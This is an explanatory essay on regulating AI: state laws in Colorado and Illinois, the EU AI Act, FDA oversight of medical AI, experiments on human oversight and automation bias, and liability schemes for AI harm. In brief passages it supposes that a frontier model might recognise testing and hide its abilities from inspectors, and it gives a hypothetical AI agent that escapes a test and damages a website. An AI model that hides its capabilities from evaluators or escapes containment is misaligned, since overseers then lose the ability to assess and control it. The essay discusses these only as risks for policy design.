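Colorado's 2024 law applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". An employer could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme that followed a recognised framework, and it also had to assess the system's likely effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite "reservations". In 2025 legislators tried to amend it but could agree only to postpone it until 30 June 2026.

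On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists four constitutional grounds: free speech, interference with trade between states, equal protection and vagueness. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it requires, or that gives officials too much freedom to decide whom to punish. xAI argued that Colorado had not adequately defined "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

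xAI's vagueness claim turns the philosophical objection that fairness has no single meaning into a legal one. It is weak against "reasonable care", a standard that courts apply in ordinary negligence cases. It has more force against "algorithmic discrimination". The law tied that term to differences in treatment or impact that were already unlawful, so judges could have drawn on decades of discrimination cases. But a developer still could not have calculated in advance how large a difference in selection rates a court would accept. Employers without any software face the same uncertainty.

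The US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. It challenged an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, and argued that the law would make developers discriminate by race and sex. Better testing could not have answered this objection, because it was to one of the law's goals.

No court decided whether Colorado's AI Act was too vague. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that a court suspended enforcement after a joint request. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the two laws.

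| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a decision | Automated technology with more than a trivial influence on a decision |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies, and developer and user answer for their share of the fault |
| Internal checks | Risk management programme and impact assessments | Neither; companies keep records for three years |
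| People affected | Notice and a way to challenge decisions | Notice, an explanation of an unfavourable decision, correction of false data and, in some cases, human review |
| Banks | Exempt in many cases | Exemption removed |

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC regrets the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" and complains that many likely users of the technology are still exempt. The law firm Goodwin calls the new law "far from a deregulatory measure" and expects many companies to keep testing their systems anyway, because they can no longer use contracts to pass the blame for discrimination to someone else.

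The new law has already led to a dispute over definitions. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the state's draft rules on when a tool "materially influences" a decision, and asked for at least twelve more months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that the promise would not bind him. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

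Illinois shows that a state can forbid discriminatory AI with a simpler law. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that Illinois amended its existing civil rights law. Since January 2026, that law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must also tell staff when they use AI, although the state has postponed the detailed rules for these notices. Illinois did not need a new theory of algorithmic fairness to pass the law, though it is too early to know how well it works.

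### Why the EU postponed its rules

The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

Without standards, companies would have had to devise their own evidence of compliance. An inspector might have rejected that evidence after the tool was on sale, or a standard published a year later might have required something else. Applying the rules from the original date would have forced many companies to do the work twice.

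Technical difficulty partly explains why the standards are missing. The committees had to write tests while researchers were still arguing about how to test AI, and no test of bias could satisfy every measure of fairness at once. But the drafts also have to go through public comment, national votes and legal checks, which take time whatever the subject. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that 14 of the 27 member states had not named a single national authority by the deadline. Technical difficulty can't explain that, since a government can choose an authority without understanding neural networks.

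The parts of the Act that did not depend on harmonised standards began on time. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. The postponement is therefore good evidence that the EU relied too heavily on standards that did not yet exist. It doesn't show whether the high-risk duties protect job applicants, because no vendor has had to comply with them yet.

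### Medical devices in the United States

Regulators have more experience with AI in medicine. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Software that checks scans for signs of disease is often a deep learning model whose weights are no easier to interpret than a hiring tool's.

The manufacturer has to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective before selling it. If a device later proves dangerous, the agency can order a recall, demand changes to the label or withdraw its authorisation. It also keeps a public database of reported injuries and malfunctions.

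The FDA also addresses the pacing problem for changes that a manufacturer can foresee. A significant change to a device normally needs a new review, which would be impractical for software that its maker retrains several times a year. Instead, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. For example, the maker of software that detects lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, describe the tests it will run each time and promise not to release a version that misses more tumours than the original. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without returning for permission, but it must go back to the agency for any change outside the plan.

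The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn. The main difference is that the FDA examines the plan, whereas most vendors of hiring tools in the EU will assess their own plans.

The FDA's success may not transfer easily to hiring, because a biopsy can show whether software was right about a tumour but no similar test can show which applicant would have been the best nurse. The FDA also has weaknesses. Rost notes that recalls of authorised devices suggest its review misses some dangers, that checks after sale depend heavily on manufacturers' own reports, and that the agency has lost about 15 per cent of its staff. It had not authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so its methods remain untested on the systems that are hardest to evaluate.

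### Rost's comparison of six regimes

Rost compared the FDA's regime with five others to find out whether oversight gets worse as AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it. He asked the same six questions about each regime and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. Three of the questions bear directly on whether a regulator can control a system: whether someone has to answer for it, whether an outside body can correct or stop it, and whether the people it affects can challenge decisions. The regimes appear here in Rost's order, from the least capable AI to the most capable.

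| Regime | Someone has to answer for the system | Outsiders can correct or stop it | People affected can challenge decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| FDA rules for medical AI | Strong | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections (as a model for AI) | Strong | Strained | Strained |
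| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing in part: "strained" | Failing |

Rost concludes that AI systems become opaque in a different way as they grow more capable. Disclosure would be enough to let inspectors examine sentencing software such as COMPAS, but if a frontier model can recognise when it is being tested, inspectors may not learn enough even with full access to its weights.

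However, the regimes that govern the most capable systems are also the weakest institutionally. The UK institute, which tests frontier models, cannot compel a company to hand over a model or stop its release. Voluntary commitments are weaker still, because developers write them, judge their own compliance and can change them at will. These regimes might have received poor ratings even if they had governed simple technology. Rost admits that he cannot tell from his sample whether the poor ratings are due to the systems' capability or the regimes' weakness, and he offers his findings as hypotheses. He also devised the questions and did all the rating himself.

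COMPAS is much simpler than a neural network that reads X-rays, yet the FDA's regime scores higher than sentencing on four of the six questions and lower on only one. At this level of capability, the quality of the institution seems to matter more than the complexity of the software. The sample can't show whether the same is true for frontier models, because none of the six regimes puts them under a regulator as powerful as the FDA. Such a regulator could demand access and block a release, but Rost points out that compulsory tests would still not be enough if a model could hide its abilities.

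### Weighing the explanations

Opacity explains very little of what went wrong in New York. The law required auditors to count applicants, and the audits failed because of missing data, loose rules and employers that published nothing. Opacity explains somewhat more of the trouble in the EU, where immature testing methods slowed work on the standards.

Weak enforcement and poor drafting both undermined New York City's Local Law 144, and each made the other worse. To prove that an employer needed an audit, an inspector would have to find out how much weight its recruiters gave to a ranking, which is slow work for a department with few specialists. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that it could act without a complaint but rarely did. Better enforcement alone would not be enough, because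 a tool with a terrible impact ratio would remain legal as long as its owner published the result.

Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues which found that industry pressure shaped the definition of a hiring tool in New York's law and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits. The pressure was more open in Colorado, where an AI company sued and the federal government supported it. But companies' opposition to a law does not show that their objections were wrong. Colorado's legislators may have found some of them convincing, and the bipartisan committee that recommended the new law included people who were free to reject them.

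Complaints about cost are harder to judge because few people have measured it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its new rules would cost businesses. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some New York employers stopped using hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. This was a loss if the tools had been choosing people better and more fairly than recruiters do, but the law's audits were not designed to show that.

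New York may soon provide better evidence about enforcement. Under a new mayor, the department has permission to employ 561 people, more than ever before, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026). The testimony, given in May 2026, listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none about hiring software. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asked about them. If the larger staff still cannot establish which employers the law covers, the main cause will be the law's wording.

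## Limits on use and human oversight

New York City let employers keep any hiring tool whose audit they published, however bad the figures were. A law can instead forbid a particular use of such a tool, or allow it only if a person makes the decision. Both rules apply whatever model the tool contains, so the regulator does not have to certify the model first.

### Two tiers and a warning label

Stanovsky and colleagues deny that benchmarks can show a model is safe, and they want regulators to classify uses instead of models. A regulator would need to know only that a product relies on deep learning and how bad the consequences of a malfunction would be.

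Where a malfunction would be serious, as in medical devices or border control, no AI system could act alone. However well the model had scored in tests, a human operator would have to check every suggestion, intervene when necessary and take responsibility for the result. Where society can tolerate a malfunction, as in games or spam filters, the product would carry a warning and users would decide whether to take the risk. Regulators would decide which of these rules applies to each use, a choice that Stanovsky and colleagues regard as a value judgement. One decision about hiring would cover every later model, whereas a regulator that approves models has to start again with each release.

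The warnings would resemble those on cigarettes and sugary food, and would describe how the product might malfunction. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Health authorities can print "smoking causes cancer" because decades of research have established it. If nobody can predict how a model will fail, whoever writes its label can say little more than that it makes mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues mention a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a live plug with a penny, a failure that hardly anyone would have thought to warn about.

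Labels also work best when the person who reads the warning bears the risk, as a smoker does. An employer warned that a hiring tool may misjudge applicants loses little if it does, and the applicants it rejects never see the label. Such a tool belongs in the upper tier.

### Uses that the law forbids

Even the upper tier allows any use as long as a person supervises it. Lawmakers in the United States and the EU have mostly chosen to govern AI through risk regulation, which tries to find and reduce a technology's dangers. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski argues that this approach also usually takes for granted that people will use the technology, and tries to fix it without asking whether they should. She calls this attitude "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Risk regulation also copes badly with harms that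 are hard to quantify, and it can make policy decisions look like technical ones.

Software that claims to read job applicants' emotions from their faces illustrates her point. A risk assessor would ask whether it is equally accurate for men and women. If it is not, the vendor can collect better data and try again. This process doesn't require anyone to decide whether employers should judge applicants by their faces at all.

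The EU's AI Act answers that question for some uses. Article 5 bans social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the indiscriminate collection of facial images to build recognition databases, among other practices. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, stresses that the Act bans practices rather than technologies. A model that reads emotions from faces may therefore be illegal in an office but legal in a video game.

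An inspector can enforce a ban on employers using software to read their staff's emotions without knowing anything about the model's weights. The inspector needs evidence of what the software reports and who uses it, which the vendor's advertising may supply. The ban applies however accurate the readings are, so nobody has to agree on a test set or a measure of fairness.

Some bans are harder to apply. An authority that accuses a company of harmful manipulation has to show harm as well as a manipulative technique, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The boundaries of a ban can also be unclear. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note that the ban on inferring emotions such as sadness does not extend to physical states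 such as fatigue, and they ask which rule applies when fatigue is a symptom of depression.

Bans on particular uses are harder to apply to general-purpose systems, which have no fixed use. A manager could upload a recording of an interview to an ordinary chatbot and ask whether the applicant seemed anxious. According to FPF, the Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems in its guidelines and tells providers not to release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way. But a chatbot uses the same ability to judge an applicant's face as it does to describe a film scene to a blind viewer. The provider can train the model to refuse the manager and help the viewer, but to enforce the ban, the regulator must still test how reliably the model does this.

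The two tiers proposed by Stanovsky and colleagues have the same problem. They suggest "clear hierarchies and decision trees" for models with several uses, but don't specify them. A chatbot could carry a warning label as a low-risk product while an employer used it to rank CVs without disclosing this.

The manager's request would also be hard to detect, since the applicant wouldn't know about it and no vendor would advertise the service. FPF found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 in the year after the bans took effect. This shows little about whether companies were obeying, because the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from August 2026 and governments were still choosing the responsible authorities, according to a European Commission report. Ireland planned to divide the work among several bodies, including its central bank, its media regulator and its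 Workplace Relations Commission.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or images of child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. Unlike the postponed duties for high-risk systems, this ban did not have to wait for technical standards, because a banned "nudification" app needs no accuracy standard. The ban should work best against companies that have to advertise for customers, since someone who runs an open-weight image model on a private computer is much harder to catch.

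### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

For most sensitive uses, including hiring, the EU relies on supervision instead of a ban. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 14, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
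- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice "automation bias." Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it requires only awareness of the bias, and that it places this duty on the provider, who does not control many of the causes. A provider that warns about over-reliance in its manual still cannot prevent an employer from giving one recruiter 400 rankings to approve in one morning.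 Under Article 26, the employer must appoint competent overseers, but it has no duty to make them aware of automation bias.

The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that a recruiter trusted the tool too much, an authority would need to know what the right decision was, and in hiring there may be no agreed answer.

### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that these requirements can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs roughly as follows:

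1. The policies permit governments to use flawed algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do what the policies expect, which is to notice when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection.
4. It still makes the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise struggle to defend.
5. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

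One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* case, where written warnings made judges' use of secret COMPAS scores easier to accept. Another comes from Detroit, where face recognition software misidentified Robert Williams and police arrested him in 2020 for a theft he had not committed. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

Some of that blame may have been fair, since detectives should check a lead before arresting anyone. But overseers deserve blame only if they had a real chance to prevent the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that someone understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A recruiter who has seconds to approve each ranking does not meet this condition.

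Green's fourth step is the hardest to prove, because nobody knows which tools governments would have rejected if the law had not offered oversight as a safeguard. The second step is easier to investigate, and psychologists have done many experiments on it.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

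| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures don't measure how often this happens in hospitals, where users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

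Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's ChatGPT advice, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse.

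The design of the review task also affects how well people catch AI errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged a mistake accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Bonuses for good work had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Hiring software may discourage disagreement in the same way if it asks recruiters for written reasons only when they disagree with its ranking.

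Other research is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover another form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

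*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation for such differences. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The mammogram results show that expertise does not always prevent this bias, but they come from an experiment designed to win the radiologists' trust.

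The evidence therefore does not support Green's second step as a universal claim about people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. But Green does not need to show that oversight always fails. Most of the policies he criticises rest on an unchecked assumption that it works, which the experiments show is unsafe.

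### How to test an overseer

If the quality of oversight varies this much, a regulator could require evidence that oversight works in a particular workplace. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to gather that evidence. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether the recruiter has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a recruiter with both can still approve everything. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work and record how often they detect and correct bad outputs.

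*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure how often people leave correct output alone, as well as how many errors they catch. Suppose a tool recommends whether to interview each of 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 100 of them. An overseer who reversed every recommendation would correct all 100 errors but introduce 900 new ones.

| Overseer | Wrong recommendations reversed | Right recommendations reversed | Mistakes remaining |
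|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Suspicious recruiter | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 110 |
| Trusting recruiter | 40 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 69 |

The suspicious recruiter catches twice as many errors as the trusting one and still leaves the results worse than the tool alone would have. If all mistakes are equally bad, oversight reduces their number only when:

share of wrong recommendations reversed / share of right ones reversed > number of right recommendations / number of wrong ones

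Here the right-hand side is 900/100, or 9. The suspicious recruiter's ratio is 8 (80 per cent divided by 10 per cent) and the trusting recruiter's is 40.

A test should also distinguish automation bias from ordinary error, since a recruiter who accepts a bad ranking might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a way to do this. People give their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and researchers count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement.

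To run such tests, someone has to know which outputs are wrong. Airport security services solve this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts, so screeners don't know when they are being tested. An employer could plant a few rankings with obvious faults, such as one where the CV reader has missed a nurse's licence. Bias against women is harder to plant or notice, because it may show only in the results for hundreds of applicants.

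Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments take money and specialist staff, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. Regulators would also have to decide how often to repeat the experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson (2018) on Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. A single early test might therefore have misled a regulator. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and experiments where the checklist gives no clear answer.

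Tests can also show how to improve oversight. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians considered six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Explanations are a less reliable aid. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

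Green could accept most of this. He wants governments to rely on what he calls institutional oversight instead of trusting individual overseers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. His proposal also addresses Kaminski's concern, because the agency has to justify using the tool before anyone starts improving it.

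Human oversight is more difficult for Stanovsky and colleagues to defend, because their objection to benchmarks also applies to it unless the overseer can judge each case without the model's help. They recognise that an overseer may become a "rubber stamp" and call for research on interfaces that keep people engaged. But a regulator can learn whether a person and a model work well together only by testing them on a sample of cases, and the next case may differ from the sample.

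### Agents that act faster or know more

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three roles for a human overseer. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results.

Keeping a person in the loop takes a lot of time when the system is an AI agent. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, an hour of the agent's work takes more than eight hours to review. Moving the person on or over the loop saves time, but the person may then discover a mistake only after the agent has sent 200 rejection letters. A stop button can't recall those letters, though it can prevent more from being sent. In some fields, such as high-frequency share trading, a person can't even monitor the system effectively.

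An employer can slow an agent down on important actions, for example by letting it arrange interviews freely but holding every rejection for a day until a recruiter has looked at it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layers of oversight like this, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. This works only if someone can identify the important actions in advance, and an agent can also do damage through a long series of steps that each look trivial.

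A system's greater knowledge is a separate problem, because more time does not help an overseer who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Overriding a system also becomes less likely to improve results as the system gets more accurate. If the hiring tool were wrong about only 10 applicants in 1,000, an overseer would need a ratio above 99 to correct more mistakes than they introduced. The trusting recruiter, whose ratio of 40 was high enough to improve on the weaker tool, would correct 4 mistakes and introduce about 10.

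*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving these people meaningful help is hard. The physicians' traffic light suggests that other models can point people to doubtful answers. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light may stay green for a wrong answer.

People can supervise parts of work they could not do themselves. A recruiter who knows nothing about intensive care can check that a nurse's licence is genuine. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also argue that trained people notice morally important details that no programmer could list in advance. In their example, software flags a man as a threat, and a guard who looks at the video sees that he is unarmed. If the same software controlled an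 autonomous weapon out of radio range, nobody could correct the error.

Human judgement would then have to come earlier, when someone decides whether to deploy the weapon and what it may attack. Similarly, if an employer's recruiters cannot keep up with a hiring agent or tell when it is wrong, the employer can still bar the agent from rejecting applicants.

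## Liability, insurance and resilience

Bans and human oversight both try to prevent harm. If nobody can predict what a model will do, the law could instead require the responsible company to pay after the model injures someone. The victim would receive compensation, and companies that expected to pay for harm would have a reason to avoid it. Kaminski notes that the risk regulation lawmakers have chosen for AI usually does not compensate injured people. It also lacks the feedback lawsuits provide when a product turns out to be more dangerous than its maker believed.

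If regulators acted only after harm occurred, they would not have to certify models they cannot understand. But this does not always remove the need to predict harm, because liability usually depends on what a careful company could have foreseen.

### Negligence and foreseeable harm

A person who sues over an accident normally has to prove negligence. This means showing that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. On this view, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

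cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm

The harm must also be foreseeable, because nobody can weigh a danger that no reasonable person would have thought of. Scherer argues that AI strains this requirement. One of his examples is C-Path, a program that analysed tissue samples from breast cancers. It found that the tissue around the tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted medical opinion. Designers want surprises like this, so they build systems whose particular actions they cannot foresee.

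A court might also treat what a system learns after sale as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that releases the original wrongdoer from liability. Victims might then have nobody to sue.

The foreseeability test is less demanding than this suggests, because a defendant generally needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play. Similarly, the vendor of a hiring tool need not foresee that its model will deduct points for career gaps. It is enough that a reasonable vendor would know that a model trained on past hiring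 decisions might disadvantage women. Vendors have had clear warning of this since 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental hiring tool because it disadvantaged women.

Opacity makes it harder to prove that a developer was careless. The injured person must identify something a careful developer would have done and show that it would have prevented the injury. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the cause might be poor data, a badly chosen training method or too little testing, and perhaps nobody can tell which. The developer can also argue that every company's models have unexplained faults and that it took as much care as anyone.

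### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil gives as examples a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a firm whose blasting hits you with rubble. Both must compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions, because courts consider these activities abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

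A court that applies strict liability has to establish only that the AI system caused the harm. It does not need to understand the model's weights or decide what careful training would have looked like. This leaves the developer, which knows most about the system, to work out which precautions are worth taking. Buiten (2022) observes that AI systems with some autonomy shift control from users to producers, which is a reason to place more of the liability on producers.

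Strict liability also affects whether companies sell a product at all. Suppose a chatbot earns its developer $15 million a year but causes $20 million of harm a year, even after the developer has taken every worthwhile precaution. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for this harm and keeps selling the chatbot, whereas under strict liability it would withdraw the chatbot to avoid losing $5 million a year.

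Withdrawing the product would be a mistake if users gained another $30 million beyond what they paid, since the total benefit of $45 million would exceed the harm. Courts are badly placed to notice users' gains. Scherer points out that people who benefited from a product do not sue, so a jury examines one failure in detail and hears little about everyone else. He adds that judges and juries tend to overestimate unfamiliar dangers.

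### Scherer's plan for certified systems

To address the difficulties he listed, Scherer proposes using liability to encourage companies to have their AI systems certified. A new agency would test AI systems and certify those it found safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but under much stricter liability rules.

| | Certified system | Uncertified system |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | Someone's negligence caused the harm | The system caused the harm |
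| Who pays | The negligent companies | Any company in the chain of development, sale or use may have to pay the whole amount and then recover shares from the others |
| If the companies cannot pay | The victim can claim from a fund that the agency runs | The plan provides no fund |

A company applying for a certificate would disclose its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Developers testing in a closed environment under the agency's rules would not face strict liability for those tests. If a certified system changed before it caused harm, a court would determine when it departed from the certified version. Only companies that handled it before then would keep their protection.

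The plan avoids giving officials the power to ban a useful product by mistake. It also makes a hospital or an employer think carefully before buying uncertified software, because anyone the software harmed could claim full damages from the buyer.

John Danaher, writing for the IEET, doubts that the agency could do its job. If AI systems act in ways their designers did not anticipate, the agency's staff cannot easily certify them as safe. He also points out that scattered developers who never intend to sell a product have little reason to seek a certificate. He still thinks the plan would probably be better than nothing.

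Danaher's objection about certification is serious because a mistaken certificate would leave victims worse off than no certificate. They would have to prove negligence against a company whose product an official agency had certified as safe. The agency could reduce this risk by certifying only systems it can test well, such as a hiring tool whose selection rates it can measure, and leaving the rest under strict liability. Later proposals would let private bodies issue such certificates.

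### Losses larger than the company

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and halves a 1 per cent risk of a $10 billion loss. It lowers the probability by half a percentage point, so its expected value is:

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

Learned Hand's formula says that the company should take the precaution, since it is worth ten times its cost. But if the company is worth $500 million, that is the most its shareholders can lose. To them the precaution is worth only:

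0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million

They save money by declining it, even though a court would certainly hold the company liable after the disaster.

The largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could survive a $10 billion claim, but they could not pay for the worst disasters. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a million deaths would amount to $10 trillion. In Noema, Weil argues that compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance. Beyond that point, he writes, the company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it might cause.

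### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to collect the money earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's compensation. The sum would reflect the catastrophic harm that the developer had risked and could never have paid for. In a simplified form:

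punitive damages = expected harm beyond the developer's means / probability of a near miss

The company worth $500 million could not pay $9.5 billion of the $10 billion loss, which at a 1 per cent risk is $95 million of expected harm. Suppose its conduct also has a 25 per cent chance of producing a near miss, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test and damages a stranger's website. The punitive damages would be $95 million / 0.25, or $380 million, which the company can afford. If the precaution halves both risks, it saves the company $47.5 million in expected punitive damages, as well as the original $2.5 million. The total of $50 million equals what the precaution is worth to society, so the company spends the $5 million on it.

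The result changes if near misses are rare. If the chance of one were 0.5 per cent, the damages would have to be $19 billion, but the company could again pay only $500 million. The precaution would then save the company $3.75 million in total, which is less than the precaution costs. Weil accepts that liability can deter large incidents only when smaller ones of the same kind are more likely.

Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A company whose agents sometimes delete customers' files could make backup copies, which would end the lawsuits but leave the agents as uncontrollable as before. Weil therefore wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how much reducing the small harm would also reduce the large one.

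American law would have to change first. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post summarising his case, Weil argues that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that the constitution permits few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation. If the damage to the website cost $1 million, an award of $380 million would be 380 times the compensation.

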